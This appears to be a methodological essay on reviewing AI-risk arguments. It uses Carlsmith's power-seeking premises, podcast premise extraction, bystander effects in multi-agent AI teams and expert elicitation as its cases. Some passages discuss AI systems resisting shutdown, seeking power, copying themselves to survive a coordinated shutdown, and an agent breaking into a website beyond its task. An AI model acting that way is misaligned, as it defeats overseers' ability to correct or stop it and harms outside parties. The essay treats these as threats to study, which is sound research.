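Birchley and Ives do not object to a thorough, transparent search, but they want reviewers to evaluate the arguments openly and not pretend to be neutral. Reviewers can do this and still use Sofaer and Strech's method. They can publish the passages with their labels, so that others can regroup them, and then appraise the arguments in a separate step under their own names. They should not drop weak arguments before that step, because a bad argument that many people believe is worth answering in writing.

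Ives later joined Strech and others to draw up a reporting standard called RESERVE. *Checklist for proper REporting of SystEmatic ReViews in Ethics (RESERVE)* (Kahrass, Gastmans and colleagues, 2023) lists 22 items, with a space beside each to note where the manuscript covers it. The standard helps readers see what the reviewers did, but it doesn't settle how to judge an argument. Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans (2025) followed RESERVE in *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide* and noted that there is no established standard for appraising such literature. They relied on peer review instead, and excluded preprints, blogs and book chapters. A rule like that would exclude much of the debate on AI risk, including most of the exchanges described below.

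### Taking an argument apart

To appraise an argument, reviewers first restate it as numbered premises and a conclusion, including any premise the author left unstated. The familiar argument about shutdown might begin like this:

1. An agent can pursue almost any goal better while it is running than after someone switches it off.
2. A capable agent will recognise this and act on it.
3. So a capable agent will resist shutdown, almost whatever its goal is.

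Reviewers then look for ways the premises could be true and the conclusion false. This argument has at least two. Resisting might hinder the agent's goals more than it advances them, for instance if people catch the agent and retrain it. Or the agent's goals might include letting people switch it off. The argument therefore needs two more premises, that resisting would advance the agent's goals overall and that those goals give no weight to human control. Most of the disagreement is about these premises.

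Next, reviewers label each premise by type. An empirical premise is about the world as it is, so people can look for evidence now. A conceptual premise depends on the meanings of words or on logic, so people can challenge it with a counterexample. A predictive premise is about the future and needs a date and a probability. A premise about what is good or bad needs its own label, because no experiment will settle it. Premise 1 above is close to conceptual, while Premise 2 is empirical for today's models and predictive for later ones.

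Reviewers then record the evidence for each premise, the best objection to it and the best reply. For example, Joseph Carlsmith's report on AI risk, covered below, discusses the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith objects that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how AI is built. The reply is that having some control doesn't guarantee having enough. Reviewers who record all this can see that the analogy gives a reason for caution but isn't enough on its own to support a probability estimate.

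An argument map puts the same information in a diagram. Each premise is a box with an arrow to whatever it supports. Premises that support a conclusion only in combination share an arrow, and independent reasons get separate ones. An objection to a premise attaches to its box, and an objection that the conclusion doesn't follow attaches to the arrow. Readers can then quickly see how much an objection weakens the case. Refuting one of three linked premises defeats the argument, but if the three are independent reasons, the other two still support the conclusion.

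### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) wrote out his premises himself, which makes his argument easier to appraise than most. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would do for them.

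| Premise (each assumes that those above it are true) | Kind | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | Predictive | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Predictive | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | Empirical and predictive | 40% | 20.8% |
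| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | Predictive | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Predictive | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | Conceptual, with a value judgment | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%, which is the overall estimate Carlsmith reported. He called it highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%.

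Changing one or two inputs is enough to move the total that far. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% also doubles the total. In the first calculation, however, the 40% for premise 3 assumes that powerful systems arrive at some point before 2070. Learning that they have arrived early, with less time to prepare, might be a reason to raise the later figures too.

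There is much more evidence about some premises than others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, with a warning that the two sets are not identical. It adds a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Anyone updating such a table needs to check which premise each new result concerns, and whether the result supports the whole premise or only a weaker version.

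Tests of what models can do bear on premise 1. Shutdown experiments partly bear on premise 3. If a model interferes with its own shutdown, its developers have failed to train that behaviour out, but because premise 3 is a comparison, researchers would also have to show that building a model without the problem is much harder than building one with it. Experiments on model organisms can help with this if researchers measure how hard the planted trait is to detect or remove.

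The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to premise 4 because it shows that models can take unintended action against an outside company. But an agent may break into a website only to finish its task, without trying to keep the access, and the premise also requires damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. The break-in therefore supports the much weaker claim that unintended harmful actions happen outside the laboratory.

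No experiment can test premise 5 directly. Relevant evidence includes tests of safeguards and the record of how quickly companies and governments react to incidents, but the 40% estimate remains mostly a judgment. Premise 6 is for philosophers to assess.

### What can go wrong when people multiply

Each probability has to be conditional on the premises before it. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is the chance that humanity loses power in a world where AI systems have already done over a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. People who forget this often end up with a combined probability that is too low. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a safeguard fails to block a self-copying model at 30%, and the chance that staff fail to notice at 30%. Multiplying gives 9%. But an overstretched security team could cause both failures. If staff miss the copy 70% of the time when the safeguard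 has failed, the right answer is 0.30 × 0.70, or 21%. Conditioning can also lower a figure, since a trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into acting before humanity loses power.

The product also covers only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that all six premises hold, but a catastrophe could happen even if some of them are false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. The forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* quotes a passage in which Carlsmith wrote that he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases, and called the adjustment unprincipled.

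People also understate the total for a long chain because few of them like to write down a probability as high as 97%. If six premises each deserve 95%, the product is 74%. Someone who lowers each one to 85% to be cautious gets 38%. Each reduction looks small, but the total is about half what it should be. Critics call this and related mistakes the multiple-stage fallacy.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who thinks Carlsmith's estimate is far too low, raises the fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. But he also filled in a shorter version of the argument, from Carlsmith's own appendix, with only three premises. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's answer for the same three premises was still about 5%. So the number of steps can't explain the gap between them, and Soares himself concluded that they disagree about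 the world. (Carlsmith's three-premise figure is weak evidence that his six-premise one was free of the fallacy, since he may have wanted the two to match.)

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether AI abilities will grow smoothly. Soares expects sudden jumps, because someone who has worked out 90% of the design of a tiny self-spreading machine doesn't get a machine with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved for years, and that something almost as good as the finished machine might still be quite powerful. Soares agreed that a nearly finished design would be useful for many things, but not for the one that mattered. Reviewers could add Carlsmith's reply to an argument map as an objection to premise 5, since gradual growth would give people more chances to correct their mistakes.

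Other critics object to the direction of the argument. Carlsmith's premises list what has to go wrong, but *Eli's review of “Is power seeking AI an existential risk?”* suggests thinking about what has to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This choice can change the estimate a lot. If someone lists six things that must go wrong and gives each a 70% chance, the risk is 12%. If the same person instead lists four things that must go right and gives each a 70% chance, the chance of safety is 24%, so the risk is 76%. In the forum discussion, Rob Bensinger made the related point that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen, which seemed to him very high.

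In the same discussion, Carlsmith accepted that the fallacy is a real concern and pointed to the appendix, where he restates the argument with fewer premises and in both directions. But he didn't accept that people should stop breaking claims into parts, because a claim left whole can hide how many things have to be true at once. He is right, because someone who gives 50% to "AI will take over" as a single event may never have noticed that it requires systems to be built, deployed, misaligned and then not stopped. It is sensible to ask for the estimate in both directions. If one list of premises gives 12% and the other 76%, the person doesn't yet have a probability worth reporting.

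Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. A proof that most possible goals favour seeking power would not show that training produces typical goals, or that real systems behave like the idealised agents in the proof. If Thorstad is right, premises 3 and 4 lose their formal support and must rest on experiments and informal reasoning.

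Carlsmith's argument can still hold despite that, since he set out to avoid relying on models of agents that maximise a mathematical function. But he is not entirely sure he succeeded. In his replies to Soares, he wrote that similar assumptions might be entering his argument unnoticed at various points and misleading him in ways that are hard to anticipate. On an argument map, this objection would apply to several arrows at once, and it would be hard to quantify.

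### Extracting premises from a whole debate

Most people who argue about AI risk in public don't list their premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, December 2025, revised September 2026) used language models to reconstruct the premises behind arguments in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers with the source and wrote the final version. The study sorted premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. It identified 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and for 76% of them the speaker had left at least one premise unstated.

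Koçak and her colleagues had 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired every optimistic one with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and the two contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then used the models to look for the premises on which each pair disagreed, and to separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if another disagreement were settled.

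Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the root disagreements but only 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the root disagreements but only 11% of the premises. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Values accounted for 11% of the root disagreements. In the debate about AI and jobs, forecasts made up 48% of root disagreements. In the debate about AI companions, speakers more often differed over values and over what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

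The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Their arguments also differ in structure. LeCun offers three parallel arguments that people can manage the risks, so a critic has to refute all three. Yampolskiy makes a single nested argument that nobody can guarantee permanent control, so refuting one important premise could defeat it.

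Birchley and Ives made their objection about ethics, where arguments depend on values throughout. If two thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk instead concern causes and forecasts, reviewers can check much more of this literature against evidence than they could in a debate about euthanasia. They will still need judgment to group the reasons, but they can then check which premises have turned out to be true.

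Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, since one host chose them, and people may reason differently in a paper than in conversation. The models also had to guess the unstated premises, on the assumption that each speaker was making sense. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, which is good evidence that the extraction works. However, Koçak and her colleagues did not judge whether any premise was true. Like a count of mentions in bioethics, their finding that 12 speakers warned of a misaligned superintelligence with no place for humans in its goals doesn't show whether the argument is sound. A review team could use their method to draft its list of reasons, then check the list against the transcripts before appraising the reasons.

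## Using realist synthesis to test claims about mechanisms

Many of the podcast guests' disagreements rested on claims about cause and effect. Such claims are hard to review because they can be true in one setting and false in another. For example, a second AI agent may catch the first one's mistakes on one project but miss them on the next, and averaging the two results would hide why they differed. Reviewers can use realist synthesis to look for the cause by asking which mechanism produces an outcome, for whom and in what circumstances.

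Ray Pawson, a social research methodologist at the University of Leeds, first described realist synthesis in 2002. In 2005, Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues set out its steps for reviewers of health policy in *Realist review*. Wong, Greenhalgh and colleagues later consulted a panel of 37 specialists and, in *RAMESES publication standards* (2013), listed 19 items that a realist synthesis should report.

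### From a first theory to a better one

A trial can show that unemployment falls after a training programme. Realist reviewers also want to know how the programme led to that result. The programme might give people new skills (the mechanism), but they will only find work (the outcome) if local employers have vacancies that need those skills (the context). A context-mechanism-outcome (CMO) statement links all three. If the programme succeeds in one town and fails in another, reviewers can check whether the second town had such vacancies.

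The work starts with a programme theory, an account of how people expect a measure to produce its results. In Pawson and colleagues' main example, a government publishes hospital ratings so that bad hospitals will improve. For this to work, the ratings have to be fair, the public has to hear about them, somebody has to act on them, and the hospital has to respond by improving its care. But the ratings may not account for how ill a hospital's patients were, or managers may put all their effort into whatever the ratings measure. Reviewers list these rival theories beside the official one and choose a few to test, because they don't have time to test them all.

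Reviewers then search for evidence repeatedly, since each version of the theory raises new questions. They can also search other fields where the same mechanism might operate. For example, research on published school ratings can help test a theory about published hospital ratings. Database searches by topic miss much of this material. In one similar review, 52% of the studies came from following up references and 35% from databases. Reviewers stop when another round of searching adds nothing to the explanation.

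Realist reviewers judge each piece of evidence by relevance and rigour. A piece is relevant if it bears on the theory under test, and rigorous if its method can support the particular inference the reviewers want to draw. Study design doesn't set a starting level of certainty, as it does in GRADE. Reviewers don't accept or reject a study as a whole, so they might use the interviews from a trial whose main result they distrust. Finally, they compare the theory with what happened in different places, write context-mechanism-outcome (CMO) statements and revise the theory. Their advice takes the form "in circumstances like these, try this".

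Pawson and colleagues advise against publishing a protocol that fixes the question in advance, because the question should change as reviewers learn more. Without such a protocol, reviewers lose a safeguard against choosing a method to suit the results. Wong and colleagues restore some of that safeguard by asking reviewers to report what they had planned and justify any changes. A team assessing an AI risk could go further and publish its first theory with a date, followed by each revision and the evidence that prompted it.

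### Are more AI agents safer than one?

Developers increasingly run AI agents in teams. The first programme theory is that a team's output is safer when its agents check each other's work. If one checker misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time, three checkers should all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The theory assumes that each agent checks as carefully in a team as it would alone, and that the agents' mistakes are independent.

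Psychologists have studied the first assumption in people for decades. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had each student sit alone in a room and talk over an intercom with what seemed to be other students. The other voices were recordings, and one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the voice was cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but the drop is large. Darley and Latané attributed it to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when several people could.

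The victim, though, only needs one person to help. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. The chance is 85% for one listener, 1 − 0.38² = 86% for two and 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% for five. So by the end of the seizure, the victim was no more likely to get help with five listeners than with one. Help also came more slowly with five, since the chance that someone had helped after 45 seconds was zero, compared with about 50% for a lone listener.

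Later research is more encouraging. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and confirmed that each person is less likely to help when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous situations. *The Psychologist* reported an experiment in which a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants went to help when alone, but only 6% did when someone else was with them. When he was large and plainly dangerous, 44% helped when alone and 40% when someone else was with them.

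For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues moved outside the laboratory and studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds of this by 1.10, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6. This is consistent with Darley and Latané, because each person can be less willing to help in a larger group even though someone in the group is more likely to. But a reviewer who knew only the mechanism could have wrongly predicted that victims are less likely to get help when more people are present.

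This research studied people, not AI agents, so it can only suggest what to look for. The most direct evidence comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams on the same jobs, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the basic team, a manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other.

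One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between catching cases and staying within budget. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than single agents on safety, measured as the share of sepsis cases caught. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, but only 5 and 1 with the remaining two.

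Srinivasan and colleagues then tested the first theory almost directly by adding reviewers. They tried separate reviewer agents, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to focus on safety. None of these reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements.

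To find out why, they had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, basic teams did all three less often than single agents. They also estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team remained after accounting for these behaviours. The table gives the averages for all five models, in percentage points. Its last column covers a different task, building a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones.

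| Arrangement | Sepsis: advantage over basic team | Sepsis: advantage left after allowing for the three behaviours | Recommender: advantage over basic team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

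On the sepsis job, the three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, which fits diffusion of responsibility. They account for almost none of the safety document's effect, so the document probably works by making each coder more cautious about its own part instead. The 84% may not be causal, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the agents' testing. Something else about a run could have led to both more testing and a better score. On the recommender job, the behaviours account for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant.

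The assumption that mistakes are independent also has problems. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, ran 22,500 trials in which a model had to solve a problem after seeing a wrong answer attributed to simulated peers. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the wrong answer every time. Peers from the model's own family lowered accuracy more than a mixed group did. Shehata and Li describe this as a bystander effect, but because the peers were always wrong, the drop could equally come from conformity, and they accept that their design can't separate the two. Either one would let a shared mistake through, so the distinction matters little for the theory about checking.

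A review team could summarise all this in three CMO statements:

1. When a manager divides a job and nobody is responsible for the whole (context), agents keep to their own parts (mechanism), so the team is less likely than a single agent to find and fix harm in the finished system (outcome).
2. When one agent is responsible for the whole, may change any part of it and can see the harm by running it (context), that agent tests and repairs the system (mechanism), and safety returns to roughly the level of a single agent (outcome).
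3. When a checker sees what other models have already concluded and tends to defer to them (context), it adopts their answer or stops working on the problem (mechanism), so a shared mistake survives the check (outcome).

The second statement's condition about seeing the harm is a guess. It would explain why adding only a safety lead helped so little on the recommender job, where basic teams noticed harm in only 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis job. It also resembles the finding that people who are with others help more when the danger is obvious. Researchers could test it by showing agents a running count of the false articles their program recommends.

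The first theory was that more agents checking each other make the result safer. The revised theory is that extra agents help if one of them is responsible for the whole result and able to change it, if the checkers can see the harm, and if they reach their own conclusions before they see anyone else's. A company can act on the revised theory, but it still doesn't cover how many agents to use, because Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with teams of nine or more and did not add agents one at a time.

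### What a mechanism adds, and how one misled doctors

Medical reviewers have usually ranked evidence of mechanisms well below trials. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine typically requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism links them. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues likewise argue in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2013) that the two kinds of evidence complement each other. A correlation may come from a hidden common cause, but this is less likely if we know how the treatment works. Knowing the mechanism also helps us judge whether a result will hold elsewhere. For example, if safety leads are effective because they run the finished system, a company should expect little from a lead who isn't allowed to run it.

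Supporters of this view have developed guidance called EBM+, which adds explicit appraisal of mechanisms to evidence-based medicine. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, 2018) recommends that reviewers check a study's methods, how well the researchers carried them out, and whether the results are stable. For the work on AI teams, reading transcripts is a sensible method. The execution was weaker because the model that labelled the transcripts had already been given each run's outcome, although it had to support every positive label with a quotation. The evidence on stability is mixed. On the sepsis job, the three behaviours accounted for at least half of the single agent's advantage in each of the four models where that advantage was large enough to analyse, but on the recommender job they consistently explained part of the differences in only one model.

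Evidence that a mechanism is real doesn't show that acting on it will improve the outcome. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of a higher risk of sudden death, and doctors used to prescribe the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo, according to results published in 1991. The drugs probably increased deaths because they could also trigger fatal rhythms.

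An AI company could make the same mistake if it found that reviewer agents catch more bugs in each part of a program and concluded that the whole program was safer. It would have confirmed one step of the mechanism without measuring the outcome.

### Rival theories, missing outcomes and artificial conditions

Two teams can read the same evidence and arrive at different theories. Pawson and colleagues admit that a realist review can't be reproduced the way a Cochrane review can. Another team might explain the sepsis results by a lack of information, since coders who work on one part may never see how the whole program performs. The group chat partly helped two of the models, which fits that explanation as well as it fits diffusion of responsibility. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by sending every coder the whole program's test results without naming a lead.

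Pawson and colleagues reply that readers can follow the reviewers' reasoning and challenge it. Readers can do this only if the reviewers write their reasoning down. Wong and colleagues found that the most common weakness of published realist syntheses was a failure to engage properly with realist explanation. Reviewers also lack a settled way to grade such work, though one group has published *A protocol to develop a Quality Assessment Tool for Realist Synthesis (QUATRES)*.

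The method also depends on observed outcomes, which seriously limits its use for harms that have never happened. A review quoted by Wong and colleagues, on laws against smoking in cars that carry children, offers a partial answer. The reviewers wanted to predict what would happen in places without such a law. They identified what had obstructed other public health laws, then checked 99 articles for evidence on each obstacle, such as public opposition and difficulty of enforcement. They concluded that public support was high, even among smokers, and that claims that such a law was unenforceable were unfounded.

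Reviewers could study how an AI system might escape human control in the same way, by testing theories about separate steps, such as why staff miss warnings. But the smoking reviewers could learn from a long history of similar laws, and there is no comparable history of AI systems permanently escaping control. A realist synthesis can therefore show which safeguards tend to fail and when, but not how likely the final outcome is.

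Results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real use either. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on jobs designed so that no solution could meet both goals. A real customer might set compatible goals, or change the budget when an agent reports a conflict. The researchers did find some transfer when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, where an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above a single agent's.

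CMO statements make the transfer easier to check because they name the conditions that must be present. A company could use its deployed teams' logs to count how often any agent ran the finished system before delivery, and how often the agent that found a problem had permission to fix it. It would also need to record how the delivered systems performed, since the heart drugs did well on every measure except deaths.

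## Running an expert elicitation

A model of the damage from a self-copying AI may depend mostly on how many copies survive a coordinated shutdown. Nobody has attempted such a shutdown, so reviewers can't get this number from logs or experiments. They have to ask people who understand hosting companies, malware and incident response to estimate it.

Relying on one expert is easy, but it can go badly wrong. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues) describes how Australia's Department of Defence forecast losses of an aircraft its forces had never flown. The team included questions with known answers and converted each expert's answers into ranges that should have contained the truth 90% of the time. The average expert's ranges contained it 36% of the time.

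Formal expert elicitation can reduce errors like these. *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), is a good model for AI. EFSA assesses food and feed risks for the EU and often lacks the data it needs. It asks risk assessors to review the published evidence systematically and turn to experts where that evidence runs out. The assessors define the problem and choose the experts and the method before any expert gives an estimate.

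### From a missing number to a range

Experts tire, so the first task is to work out which unknown quantities matter. For example, a team that studied AI-assisted hacking didn't ask about any step of an attack that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI could not raise the chance of success by much.

Next, reviewers define each quantity so that somebody could in principle observe it. "How hard would it be to get rid of a self-copying model?" doesn't specify what to observe. A better question is: "Suppose a model has copied itself to 100 rented servers in at least ten countries, and its developer and the hosting companies start a coordinated shutdown within a day. How many of the 100 copies are still running 30 days later?" Although nobody will run this experiment, someone who did could answer the question by counting the copies still running.

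Ambiguity is hard to spot in questions you wrote yourself. In the aircraft study, some questions asked for ratios, and experts were unsure whether to give A relative to B or B relative to A. Another question had two equally valid readings, which the organisers discovered only when the experts discussed it, so they split it in two. Trying the questions on a few outsiders first takes little effort and catches some of these ambiguities.

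The organisers then choose the experts and record how they chose them. Hemming and colleagues invited 113 people, from new graduates to principal engineers, and 23 agreed to take part. A report should give both figures, because the people who accept may differ from those who decline. It should also list any stake the experts have in the answer. Staff at AI companies have such a stake, but they may know about unpublished incidents that a panel without them could miss.

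Every expert gets the same evidence file. For the shutdown question, it might contain past efforts to take down networks of infected computers, the results of copying tests, and hosting companies' response times. Without a shared file, two experts may disagree only because they have read different things. But the file can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number just seen. If it opens with somebody's estimate that 5% of copies would survive, many answers will probably be close to 5%. Organisers can leave other people's estimates of the target quantity out of the file until the experts have answered once in private.

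To get a range, the IDEA protocol (described below) uses four questions in a fixed order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number?
2. Realistically, what is the highest?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes experts think about both before they settle on a best estimate. Letting them state their own confidence also reduces overconfidence, compared with demanding a 90% range. The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level, such as 90%. Suppose an expert says that at least 10 and at most 40 copies would survive, with a best estimate of 20 and 60% confidence. The analyst stretches the range by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. The low end moves from 10 below the best estimate to 15 below,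 and the high end from 20 above to 30 above, which gives a range of 5 to 50. Experts should see the stretched range and correct it if it doesn't match what they believe. In the aircraft study, stretching changed some ranges so much that they were almost useless.

The experts also write down their reasons, which readers can check later even if nobody can check the number. In the aircraft study, a second facilitator took notes on the discussion and recorded over 207 factors that could raise or lower losses. Finally, the experts see each other's answers and reasons, which helps them decide whether to revise their own.

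### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Three widely used protocols follow roughly these steps but differ in how experts interact and how their answers become one.

| | What the experts do | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise, often over three rounds | The organisers usually take the mean or median of the last round |
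| IDEA | Answer privately, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and answer privately once more | The organisers average the experts' distributions, usually with equal weights |
| SHELF | Answer privately, discuss, and then work out a joint answer with a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution |

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed Delphi in the 1950s. Because the experts never meet, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without embarrassment. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review of its use by ecologists, counts this reduced social pressure as a major strength. Delphi also works for hundreds of people in different countries. However, experts who only read a summary can't question each other, so a misunderstanding may go uncorrected through every round. Delphi also has so many variants that a report needs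 to describe which one the organisers used.

In the IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer the questions privately, discuss them as a group without having to agree, and then answer privately again. Five to nine experts are enough. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the procedure.

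In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the experts combine their judgments as a group. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes a facilitator guiding them as they share information and move towards consensus. O'Hagan (2023), in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, explains that the group's task is to find the view a "rational impartial observer" would hold after hearing the whole discussion. SHELF doesn't require the experts to end up believing exactly the same thing themselves, since they seldom do.

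The choice matters most when experts disagree. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that fewer than ten copies survive the shutdown and another gives 10%. IDEA's equal weights produce 50%, however good each expert's reasons are. A SHELF group might find that the second expert had overlooked the hosting companies' power to cut off payment, and settle on 75%. This would improve the estimate if the point about payment is right, but worsen it if the first expert was just more persuasive. A SHELF report should therefore include the experts' private answers from before the discussion, so readers can see how far apart they were.

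IDEA is probably the best default for most AI risk assessments, because it lets experts clear up misunderstandings without pressing them to agree. SHELF needs a good facilitator, although its developers believe an untrained person who follows their documentation carefully can do a competent job.

### What reduces overconfidence

The aircraft study is useful because its organisers could check the answers to 14 of its questions. Averaging, the simplest remedy, had the largest effect. The equal-weight average of nine experts' distributions gave 90% ranges that contained the right answer 13 times out of 14, better than any individual, partly because those ranges were about twice as wide as a typical expert's. Wider ranges are an improvement when individuals are as overconfident as these were, but they won't give a decision-maker a precise figure.

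After the discussion, eight of the nine experts did better. Their ranges typically contained two or three more of the 14 correct answers than before, and seven experts' best estimates moved closer to the truth. The group's ranges contained 13, as before. Some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time, since no comparison group did so without discussion. An earlier test had similar results. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled judgments almost always beat individual ones, and that feedback and revision helped to remove ambiguous language.

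In the aircraft study, neither years of experience nor experts' ratings of themselves predicted who would do well, which agrees with several earlier studies. This is a reason to recruit people with different kinds of knowledge and not to let the most eminent person decide. But only 20 experts finished, and the analysts had to drop 11 of them from the scoring because they had looked up or already knew at least one answer. Some had opened links in the questionnaire that the organisers had told them not to open.

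Experts can also anchor on the group's average when they revise their answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) re-examined the answers of nine security experts and found that the answers moved closer together between rounds, but that the experts rarely mentioned the group's average in their reasons. Convergence may mean that the experts learned from each other, or only that nobody wanted to be the outlier. Comparing the reasons from both rounds can help to tell which. Organisers can also test whether the result improves when they weight experts by their scores on questions with known answers, as in Cooke's classical model.

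### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 AI risks using the Delphi method. The team, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis.

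The team recruited through its own database, experts' recommendations of colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. It could track responses for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The 272 who took part came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked at a company developing the most advanced AI. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

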